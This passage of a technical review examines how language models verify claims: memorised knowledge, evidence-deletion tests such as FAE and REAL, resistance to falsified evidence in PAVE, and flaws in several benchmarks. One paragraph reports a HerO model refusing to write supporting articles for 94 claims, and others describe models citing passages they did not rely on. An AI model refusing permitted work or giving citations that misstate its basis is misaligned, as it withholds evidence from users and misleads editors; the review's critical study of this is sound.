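| Memorised verdict | Useless | Useless | Mostly useless |
| Wording | Helps | Helps | Helps |

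Testing a model on claims about events after its training, or about invented names, removes both its background knowledge and any verdicts it has memorised. Separating the effects of the two requires newly written claims about facts that were known before training.

### Claims about later events

The *VeriTaS* benchmark adds newly fact-checked claims every quarter, so models can be tested on claims from before and after their training cut-offs. *VeriTaS* (2026) reports that without web search, the models' average mean squared error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 after their cut-offs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Always answering "not enough information" (NEI) would have done little worse than the average model. The error also rose on claims without images or video, so the growing share of videos doesn't explain the increase.

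Wording cues shouldn't stop working when a model's training data ends. The models must have owed much of their earlier success to stored knowledge or memorised verdicts, though the comparison doesn't show which.

A recent claim isn't necessarily new to a language model. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025. They had six language models write a fact-checking article for each claim from memory, then measured how closely its facts matched those in the human fact-checker's article. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the model's article passed the threshold on all three similarity measures.

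One of those claims, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The town, Scarborough, did this, but in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age of 30 for senators.

He et al. call such claims contaminated. The word usually refers to memorised test items, but in these examples the model needs only ordinary knowledge. The percentages are also rough, because the two measures based on meaning agreed with human judgements in only 76% and 82% of a sample, and the researchers had chosen the threshold to fit that sample.

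When the models could search the web, they still did better on the flagged claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, with a macro-F1 of 61.2% on flagged claims and 49.9% on the rest. He and colleagues attribute such gaps to stored knowledge, which lets a model find the right evidence with less searching. But there are probably more web pages about older facts, so the flagged claims may be easier for anyone to check.

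### Masked and invented names

Removing names from a claim should make it harder for a language model to recall anything about the claim, while leaving most of the wording in place. Lu and Setiawan removed the names from 2,795 AVeriTeC claims and gave the claims to a model without evidence. Its overall accuracy changed by only 3.2 points because it became more accurate on one verdict and less accurate on the other, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The small overall change therefore does not show that memory hardly mattered, and this test needs results for each verdict.

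Masking has a drawback, which Lu and Setiawan acknowledge. A claim that some unnamed person won some unnamed election is hard to judge for anyone, so part of the change may come from lost information. Replacing the names with invented ones in both the claim and the evidence avoids this, because the evidence still settles the claim. *SynthWorlds* (2025) defines the difference in scores as the knowledge advantage:

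KA = P_real − P_synthetic

P_real is the score with real names and P_synthetic the score on the same task with invented ones.

Tests that replace facts in the evidence have to do so thoroughly. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed facts in retrieved passages to see whether models would answer from the passages or from memory. At first they left the passage titles unedited, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory.

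Even a careful replacement doesn't directly measure how often a model recalls the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions on each. They made ten versions of each text with invented names, dates and numbers, under rules that kept the content consistent, such as requiring the dead and injured to add up to the total casualties.

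All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The drop reached 15.7 points for some types of question. But the wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones, so familiar names apparently help a model work with a text even when it takes its answer from the text rather than from memory. The test used questions rather than claims, but a knowledge advantage in fact-checking could have the same explanation.

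### Wording or a memorised benchmark

The most direct comparison of wording and memorisation comes from natural language inference. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy language models kept. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy.

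Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Memorisation does not seem to explain the difference, since it should help most with the better-known texts. The researchers found 72% of the first sentences from one part of ANLI in the public training data of the OLMo models, compared with 21% for MultiNLI. Across 80 comparisons, models kept no more on examples whose first sentence appeared in that data than on the others.

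This check finds only exact copies, and mostly of the source texts rather than the full test examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore built 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, with a negation word in 39% of their contradictions, and others avoided the known cues.

| Words left in the new examples | MultiNLI style | Without known cues |
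|---|---|---|
| All except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Nouns and verbs only | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The figures are the shares of above-chance accuracy that the models kept. All eight models kept more on the MultiNLI-style examples when only the nouns were missing. The order reversed when the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never" (they didn't run this second test on one of the models). None of the models could have memorised these examples, so they can use wording cues without any training on the task. But with all the words present, they scored 93% to 98% on the examples without cues, so they don't need the cues to do well.

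A similar result on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, evidently came from the models' stored knowledge of biology. Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes-or-no questions. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the questions scored 64.5%, just below the 64.9% for always giving the most common answer. A fact-checking benchmark could resemble either dataset, so a language model's claim-only score should be reported with the score of a trained claim-only classifier.

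### The case for checking without retrieval

A fact-checker might deliberately use what a language model already knows instead of searching for evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching is slow, depends on what is available, and can mislead the verifier with irrelevant passages. The paper compares 18 methods on nine datasets, using three fairly small language models.

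Their own method, INTRA, estimates whether a claim is true from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token of the claim at each layer, instead of asking the model for a verdict. For every layer in the middle third of the network, INTRA takes a weighted average over the tokens, and a linear classifier turns that average into a probability that the claim is true. A regression then combines the layers' probabilities into one score. The researchers trained these added parts on claims made from PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, and left the language model itself unchanged.

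The comparison method gave a language model five Google search snippets and asked for a verdict. It used the same model as INTRA, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 worked without search. The figures below are AUC in per cent, so 50 is chance.

| Claims | INTRA | Llama with search | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (INTRA's training domain) | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Cities ("The city of Zürich is in Switzerland") | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
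| AVeriTeC | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact (real claims in 25 languages) | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| Average without PopQA | 76.2 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

With one language model, INTRA matched the search-based method on average, but search was two points ahead when the PopQA dataset was excluded. With the other two models, search led by five to seven points even with PopQA included. INTRA was faster, taking 56 milliseconds per claim (measured on one of the other two models), compared with 950 for search. Vazhentsev and colleagues also suspect that the simple template datasets, such as Cities, have leaked into the development of these methods.

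On the two sets of real claims, which matter most here, search did much better than INTRA. Some of that lead may come from leaked evidence, since Vazhentsev and colleagues don't mention excluding fact-checking sites from the Google results. On AVeriTeC, GPT-4.1, a larger model, did better from memory than a small model did with search, though it may have partly relied on memorised verdicts, because the claims date from 2020 or earlier.

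### The case against

The knowledge stored in a language model goes out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on medical questions and found outdated knowledge in all of them. When *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) changed questions to ask about an earlier year's guidelines, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. A model checking from memory could therefore misjudge claims about today's medical advice as well as a politician's statement about the advice ten years ago.

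INTRA's score may also depend partly on how claims are presented. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that signals of truth in a model's hidden states weaken after superficial changes to a statement's presentation. The TruthfulQA audit found a related problem in which a classifier using Llama's internal representations learned the style of true answers.

The most serious objection is that nobody can check what the verdict is based on. A score of 0.98 for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris comes with no source, so an editor who doubts the score has to research the claim themselves.

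Citations are limited evidence that a model used the passages it was given. Abbas and colleagues tested six models that answered questions from retrieved passages with citations. In the cases their test could classify, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory. For the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers still carried a citation. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the answer did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory.

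### Deleting the sentences a model cited

Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE) tests whether a verifier's verdict depends on the sentences it cites. Deng, Cao and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, introduced it for language models that return a verdict along with the numbers of the sentences behind it. The test has four steps:

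1. Give the model the claim and a numbered set of sentences, and record its verdict and citations.
2. Delete every sentence it cited.
3. Ask again with the same claim and the remaining sentences.
4. Delete any newly cited sentences and repeat, for four rounds of deletion in all.

In one example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The model labels it "supported" and cites the first sentence. When that sentence is removed, the label should change to "not enough information" (NEI), but the model still outputs "supported" and cites the seventh sentence, which doesn't support the claim.

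The test uses only claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", and accuracy always means agreement with the original label. Accuracy should therefore fall to zero once the evidence is gone. If a₀ is the accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each deletion, the three measures are

Immediate sensitivity: IS = 1 − a₁/a₀

End-state retention: ER = 1 − a₄/a₀

Ideal offset: IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

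Higher is better for all three. The second has a confusing name, since a high end-state retention means the model retained very little of its accuracy. The third doesn't divide by a₀, so it favours inaccurate models. A model that never changes its verdicts would score 5% if it started with 95% accuracy and 50% if it started with 50%.

These are the results on FEVER, in per cent. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

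| Verifier | Accuracy at the start | IS | ER | IO | Accuracy after one deletion | Accuracy after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 | 85.8 | 85.6 |

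Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama the most accurate of these verifiers and by far the least sensitive to deletion. Its IS of 10.75% means that a₁/a₀ is 0.8925, so it kept about 89% of its accuracy. In absolute terms, it still gave the original label for 85.8% of claims after the sentences it had cited were deleted, and three more deletions made almost no difference.

### Why a verdict can survive

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on stored knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but a verdict can also stay the same for several other reasons.

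The remaining sentences may still settle the claim. Llama cited 69.4% of the gold evidence in the first round and Gemini 66.7%, so roughly a third remained after the first deletion, along with any valid evidence that annotators had missed. FAE has no human check for this, but when people checked the deletion tests by Atanasova and colleagues, they found that more than half of the verdicts that all three models had kept were justified.

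Gemini kept a quarter of its accuracy after one deletion but almost none after four, which suggests that it had mostly been using other evidence. Llama was still right on 26.7% of claims at the end, so it is more likely to have relied on memory. However, a model may answer NEI in the last round because hardly any text is left, so low final accuracy doesn't prove that it had based its earlier answers on the evidence.

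The most likely explanation for the fine-tuned Llama's IS of 10.75% is its training data. Deng and colleagues excluded NEI claims, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently included no examples with NEI as the answer. The model may have learned that every claim is either supported or refuted. If so, the score would result from the missing labels and would be weak evidence about memory. Training another version with well-constructed NEI examples would test this.

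A model can also use the evidence when it is available and its memory when it isn't. A low IS therefore shows that the model didn't need the cited sentences for its verdict, but the model may still have used them when they were available. Abbas and colleagues tested a related measure, the drop in an answer's probability when a passage is removed. They found that it was weak at distinguishing answers based on memory from answers based on the passages, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

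Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of stored knowledge in Llama's hidden states. As they deleted evidence, these states moved towards those the model had when it received only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. But an input with fewer sentences is more like a claim on its own, so the states should move somewhat in that direction whatever the model relies on. Running FAE on texts with invented names would be more informative, because the model couldn't get the verdict from memory.

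*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also withholds evidence from models. Because models often answer correctly from memory, it doesn't treat every definite verdict as a clear error. But in an FAE test that tells the model to use only the supplied evidence, a definite verdict given without evidence violates the instruction even if it is true.

### REAL: training on pairs with and without evidence

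Deng and colleagues' remedy, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), uses each training claim twice. The first copy comes with all the sentences S, and the model should return the correct verdict l* and the gold evidence E*. The second comes with S_abl, the same sentences minus the gold evidence, and the model should return NEI and cite nothing. The loss is

L = −log P(l*, E* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S_abl)

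where c is the claim and ∅ means no citations. The invented verifiers below show why both terms are needed.

| Invented verifier | Probability of the right output, full text | Probability of NEI, evidence deleted | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its verdict | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Always answers NEI | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 3.10 |
| Follows the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

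Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so it has no reason to prefer the last verifier to the first.

The second copy is correct only if the deletion removes all the evidence. If any evidence remains, training with REAL teaches the model to ignore it. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B each mark the evidence for every claim, then added the sentences marked by a majority to the annotations. This mainly improved the model's citations. On SciFact, strict accuracy was 84.86% with the completed annotations and 67.40% without them, while IS was above 92% in both cases.

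After REAL training on FEVER, Llama had an IS of 99.06% and a label accuracy of 95.66%. The researchers then tested it on three other datasets without further training. The middle version in the table has the completed annotations but not the second copy of each claim, so comparing it with REAL shows the effect of the deletion training.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | IS | Completed annotations only: accuracy | IS | REAL: accuracy | IS |
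|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18 | 10.75 | 96.06 | 10.80 | 95.66 | 99.06 |
| SciFact | 90.04 | 9.77 | 91.07 | 14.35 | 89.39 | 92.19 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91 | 9.24 | 91.08 | 13.10 | 88.90 | 92.64 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45 | 3.92 | 84.79 | 7.68 | 74.86 | 95.58 |

The 99.06% is less impressive than it looks because REAL trains the model to do almost exactly what IS measures. A model could also get that score with a shortcut. In the Queen example, the decisive sentence opens the article. If that is common in FEVER, the model could learn to answer NEI whenever the opening is missing. Such a narrow rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the high scores on SciFact and Check-COVID, whose texts come from scientific and medical sources. The paper doesn't report a control that deletes the same number of irrelevant sentences, which would be a good test because a verifier that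 follows the evidence should then keep its verdict.

The lack of NEI claims leaves another gap. REAL's second copies keep the rest of the original text, but a real search may return a passage that shares most of the claim's words without settling it. Verifiers that recognise one kind of insufficient evidence can fail badly on another, as the experiments on NEI training showed. FAE also does not include partial deletions, such as removing a single adverb, which older verifiers often failed to notice.

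The deletion training also lowers accuracy on every dataset compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The drop is about two points or less on three datasets but ten on Climate-FEVER, where REAL scores 74.86% and ordinary fine-tuning scores 84.45%. Deng and colleagues write that better grounding doesn't reduce performance. This holds for their comparison with models that had no fine-tuning, such as the original Llama, which scores 69.35% on Climate-FEVER.

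REAL has higher strict accuracy on Climate-FEVER than ordinary fine-tuning (68.69% compared with 61.85%), but the completed annotations account for the gain, since strict accuracy was 74.86% with those annotations and no deletion training. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources, and REAL may have made the model too likely to answer NEI when it has to combine them. Or some of those sentences may not settle the claim, and the other versions may have found the right label by guessing or from memory. Deciding between these explanations would require someone to read the evidence for the claims that only the other versions labeled correctly.

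### Models that remain untested

Deng and colleagues tested five language models without fine-tuning: the four in the FEVER table and Qwen-2.5-7B. They applied REAL only to the two smallest, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On FEVER, REAL raised the Qwen model's IS from 59.95% to 99.04%. They used one random seed throughout, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

The study includes none of the strongest models of 2026, no Claude model, and no full-sized GPT or Gemini model, so its results may not apply to them. A larger model knows more, so it has more opportunity to answer from memory, but it may also be better at following an instruction to use only the supplied text. Size alone didn't predict the outcome in the study, since Qwen-2.5-32B's IS on FEVER was only seven points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version's. FAE needs five answers per claim and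 no access to a model's internals, so anyone who can prompt a newer model can run FAE on it.

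## Language models faced with wrong, poor or conflicting evidence

Deleting the evidence leaves a model with too little information to judge a claim. A live search may instead return a false passage, or a good passage among pages of irrelevant text. The model then has to weigh the retrieved text against what it learned in training.

### PAVE: verdicts before and after the evidence

PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation) measures how a model handles evidence that conflicts with the verdict it gives without evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first give the model a claim with no evidence and ask ten times for a verdict of "support" or "refute". They count the model as confident about that claim if all ten verdicts agree, and as uncertain otherwise.

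The next step depends on whether the model was right. If it was wrong, it receives accurate evidence, and the correction rate (CR) is the share of these claims on which it switches to the right verdict. If it was right, it receives falsified evidence, and the persistence rate (PR) is the share on which it keeps the right verdict. The margin combines the two:

Margin = CR + PR − 1

Suppose a model judges 100 claims from memory and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. It corrects 30 of the 40 wrong verdicts when given accurate evidence, so CR is 0.75. It keeps 24 of the 60 right verdicts when the evidence is false, so PR is 0.40 and the margin is 0.15. The table compares this model with some simpler ones.

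| Invented verifier | CR | PR | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Always follows the passage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never changes its verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A verifier that follows its evidence perfectly therefore scores no better than random guessing. A negative margin means that false evidence changes the model's answer more often than accurate evidence does.

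GPT-4o produced the false evidence either by replacing names, places and dates in the real evidence or by writing a new passage that argued for the opposite verdict. A second part of the benchmark uses accurate evidence about events from 2024 and 2025 that happened after the models were trained.

The benchmark has over 7,000 claims according to the introduction, but 14,861 according to the later description (10,866 in the first part and 3,995 in the second). It is therefore unclear how many claims the main results are based on.

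### Results for seven models

The first four columns of figures below cover all the claims in the first part and are derived from the published rates. The last column is the margin that Sun and colleagues report.

| Model | Right without evidence | CR | PR | Margin, all claims | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 43.5% | 70.2% | +0.137 | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 52.2% | 55.0% | +0.072 | +0.085 |
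| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 53.3% | 49.2% | +0.024 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% | −0.172 | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | −0.111 | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 27.0% | 39.8% | −0.331 | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 33.7% | 30.7% | −0.356 | −0.661 |

The two margins differ because the published one is a sum. Sun and colleagues calculate one margin for confident verdicts and one for uncertain verdicts, then add them. For DeepSeek-v3 this gives

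(0.7170 + 0.4075 − 1) + (0.4405 + 0.6699 − 1) = 0.235

The published scale runs from −2 to 2. DeepSeek was uncertain about only 7% of the claims, yet those claims contribute almost half of its score. When every claim counts equally, the gap between the best and worst models is much smaller, and GPT-4o-mini scores nearly the same as Llama3-8B.

All seven models corrected fewer of their errors when they had been confident, and five also kept more of their correct verdicts. DeepSeek, for example, corrected 41% of its confident errors, compared with 67% of its uncertain ones, and kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts, compared with 44% of its uncertain ones.

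The negative margins are surprising, since a model shouldn't find false evidence more persuasive than accurate evidence. One likely reason is that the false passages were clearer. GPT-4o wrote many of them to contradict the right verdict, while some of the accurate evidence consists of garbled snippets from the web. Consistent with this, the newly written passages misled every model except Llama3-8B more often than the passages with replaced names did. Some of the replacements probably also made a passage irrelevant. In one example, an American air campaign is moved from Yemen to Oman and from 2025 to 2026, so the passage no longer contradicts a claim about Yemen. Three annotators checked 100 of the false passages and found that 88% gave the intended misleading signal.

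Llama3-8B may also have tended to answer "support" whenever it received a passage. It corrected 97% of its errors about new events, compared with 26% for Gemini and 25% for Phi-4. But every claim in the new-events part is true, so a model that always answered "support" would score 100%. If most claims in the first part are false, the same tendency would explain Llama's poor results there. Separate rates for true and false claims would test this.

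The ranking is not very stable either. On 3,000 health claims with more than two possible verdicts, Llama3-8B's margin was −0.007 and Phi-4's was −0.001, so the large gap between them disappeared. The larger Llama3-70B reached 0.50 in a separate comparison, well above DeepSeek. Mistral's 14.7% without evidence is also far below what random guessing between two verdicts would get, which suggests a problem with how it answered or with the scoring.

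### Choosing between memory and evidence by consistency

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to decide, claim by claim, whether to trust the evidence. The model judges the claim five times without the evidence and five times with it, and each run gives a probability that the claim is true. The method then measures how much the probabilities vary between runs:

JSD = H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(each probability)

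H is the binary entropy, which is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when the probability is 0.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if all five runs give 0.9, and about 0.51 if three runs give 0.9 and two give 0.1.

The method subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) with evidence from the JSD without it. If the result is at or below a threshold between −0.08 and −0.06, the evidence has made the model clearly less consistent, and the method returns the verdict the model gave without evidence. Otherwise it returns the verdict based on the evidence. It will therefore still return a wrong verdict if a false passage leads the model to that verdict in every run.

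The researchers tested each claim once with correct evidence and once with incorrect evidence, then averaged the two accuracies. Their method beat every alternative they tried on four of six models, and its average accuracy ranged from 57% to 63% across the six. Its lead was 6.6 points on Mistral-7B but only 0.1 on GPT-4o-mini.

Always following the passage would score 50% on this test, so the improvement over that is modest. The comparison also lacks a version that ignores the evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of the PAVE claims correctly from memory and scored 63.0% with the new method. If the test claims were similar, it would have scored much higher without the evidence.

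### Two standards for a good verdict

PAVE and the tests of evidence use can give opposite scores to the same answer. For example, PAVE includes the true claim that loopholes in the American tax code encourage companies to ship jobs overseas, along with a false passage describing a tax code that rewards companies for investing at home.

| What the model receives | Right verdict if only the evidence counts | Right verdict if truth counts |
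|---|---|---|
| Accurate passage | Supported | Supported |
| False passage | Refuted | Supported |
| No relevant passage | NEI | Supported, if the model knows |

The symmetric test set, VitaminC and the deletion test in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* use the first standard. PAVE uses the second standard for its false passages, and its prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. A model that follows instructions should behave differently in the two kinds of test, so a low margin in PAVE doesn't contradict a high score on the symmetric set.

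Following the evidence is the better standard when someone has already chosen the source, as when a model checks a summary against the original article or a scientific claim against a particular paper. It also suits a newsroom where an editor reads the cited passage before publishing. If the passage is wrong, a model that silently overrides it would hide the problem from the editor.

Resisting false evidence matters more when a system searches the open web and shows its verdicts directly to the public. Anyone can publish a false page, and a model that treats everything it retrieves as true is easy to manipulate.

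But a model that resists false passages by relying on memory alone can't tell them from true passages about events after its training. A page about Simona Halep's 2019 Wimbledon title would contradict what a model trained in 2018 had learned, just as a made-up page would. PAVE tests false passages and new events in separate parts, but a deployed model has to work out which of the two it has been given. The passage's date and publisher would help, as would a second source, but PAVE's prompt contains only the claim and the passage.

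When evidence conflicts, the safest response for a model in public use is probably to report the conflict or search again. PAVE can't reward either response because it accepts only two verdicts.

### Altered evidence in four languages

The same conflict makes a test from November 2026 hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* uses 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, and damages the evidence in four ways:

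- **Random deletion** removes sentences at random.
- **Targeted deletion** removes the sentences most similar to the claim.
- **Misleading edits** change details in those same sentences.
- **Replacement** swaps sentences for unrelated ones in the same language.

Each method affects either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targets. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent.

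| Evidence | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| Targeted deletion, 40% | 55.8 | not reported |
| Misleading edits, 40% | 22.1 | 30.5 |
| Misleading edits, 70% | 16.8 | 24.2 |

Misleading edits did by far the most harm, and the study concludes that such models fail worst when evidence looks relevant but contains subtle changes. That conclusion is fair for someone who wants to know the truth. But if an edit removes the contradiction between the evidence and the claim, the evidence no longer supports a verdict of "refuted", so much of the drop in performance could come from models correctly following the evidence they were given. Similarly, "not enough information" (NEI) may be the right answer after a targeted deletion, though the test counts it as an error.

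None of the study's claims is labelled "supported", and its accuracy figures count an answer as right only if it is "refuted". In English, 181 of the 190 claims are labelled "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would score at least 95%, well above Llama. The German accuracy of 70.53% doesn't fit the study's description, because it corresponds to 134 of 190 claims and only 109 German claims are labelled "refuted".

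This also affects the comparison between languages. With undamaged evidence, Llama's accuracy was 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian, and rose to 64.2% and 50.5% when the claims were machine-translated into English. The model may understand English better, or it may be more likely to answer "refuted" in English. Testing the model on true claims in each language would distinguish these explanations.

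Two stronger language models also graded Llama's explanations. On English claims, the heaviest misleading edits lowered the grade from one of them, DeepSeek R1, only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, while accuracy fell by 63 points. The study suggests that such grading underestimates the damage. However, the graders were given the same altered evidence and told not to recheck the claim, so an explanation that followed the altered text faithfully deserved a good grade. Three of the five grading criteria were kinds of bias, such as political bias, which an edited fact would hardly affect.

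### Good evidence in a long prompt

Accurate evidence can also fail to help. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tested five open models on claims from HoVer, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER, with "supported" and "refuted" as the only verdicts. It placed the gold evidence at eleven positions, from the start of the prompt to the end, and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The prompts ranged from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

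Accuracy generally fell as the prompts grew longer. It was usually highest when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent, with the evidence four fifths of the way through the prompt.

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and evidence, no filler | With filler, best length | With filler, worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 58 | 63 | 61 | 59 |
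| FEVEROUS | 62 | 82 | 83 | 70 |
| ClimateFEVER | 83 | 84 | 65 | 44 |

On FEVEROUS, adding the evidence alone raised the model's score by 20 points. With the evidence at the very start of the prompt, the model scored 83% or 84% regardless of prompt length. With the evidence 70% of the way through an 8,192-token prompt, it scored 64%, losing nearly all of the benefit.

On ClimateFEVER, the models did worse with the long prompt than with no evidence, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell as low as 33%. The published figures imply that about 72% of these claims share one label, so always giving the rarer label would score about 28%. The filler seems to have pushed the models towards that label, which is a different fault from overlooking the evidence. The label imbalance also means that Llama 3.1 8B's claim-only accuracy of 72% is no better than always giving the more common label.

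Larger models did better within the Llama family, but Qwen3-32B was less sensitive to length and position than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. An article about llamas is also easy to recognise as a distraction. Passages from a real search may well do more harm because they are on the same subject as the claim and some contradict each other. A developer can reduce the problem by supplying fewer passages and putting the best ones first or last, if the search component can rank them reliably.

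### When the model's leanings shape the search

In some systems, a language model also influences which evidence it later receives. HerO, the runner-up in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim and uses them as search queries. These can find better matches than a short claim because they share more vocabulary with real articles, but their content comes from the model's memory and assumptions.

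Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much the slant of model-written articles affects fact-checking, using 500 AVeriTeC claims and a version of HerO built on Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to write articles supporting the claim, articles refuting it, or balanced ones, and ran the rest of the system separately for each.

The searches returned different evidence. Overlap, measured as the number of shared documents divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists, was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the evidence as unique to each version, which is a little high. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.42 means that about 41% of each list is missing from the other, and 0.56 means about 28%. The evidence found with the balanced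 articles was closer to that found with the refuting ones, so even a neutral instruction may bias the search against the claim.

The final verdicts changed much less. Supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. The other versions changed no share by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verifier is robust to differences in the evidence, but stable totals are weak support for this because changes on individual claims can cancel out. For a claim that the politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud, the original system and the three altered versions gave three different verdicts. Counting how many claims changed verdict would be a better test.

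The model also refused, at least once, to support 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19". There were only two claims it refused to refute. If a claim sounds harmful, the search for supporting evidence may therefore start from a refusal instead of an article. This does little damage when the claim is false, but a true claim on a sensitive subject could lose evidence in its favour. A claim's wording can also affect the verdict in this way, and a test that supplies fixed evidence would miss it.

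### PolitiFact claims with search and curated context

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on its six-step scale, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that they lacked the information.

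Some of the models had extra reasoning or web search. In a second condition, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable collection of about 24,000. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, and the last column gives the scores when models received six summaries.

| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
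| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Random guessing would score about 0.16. Reasoning helped little, search helped the GPT models a lot, and the summaries raised scores by 233% on average. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by their access to the right information and reason adequately when they have it.

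The summaries can't support that conclusion because they leaked the answers. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of the claims, the six summaries included the one for the claim being checked. The model only had to find the matching summary and copy its rating. The lead author's institution, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, summarized the study in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, which describes the collection as high-quality evidence and doesn't mention that it included the verdicts.

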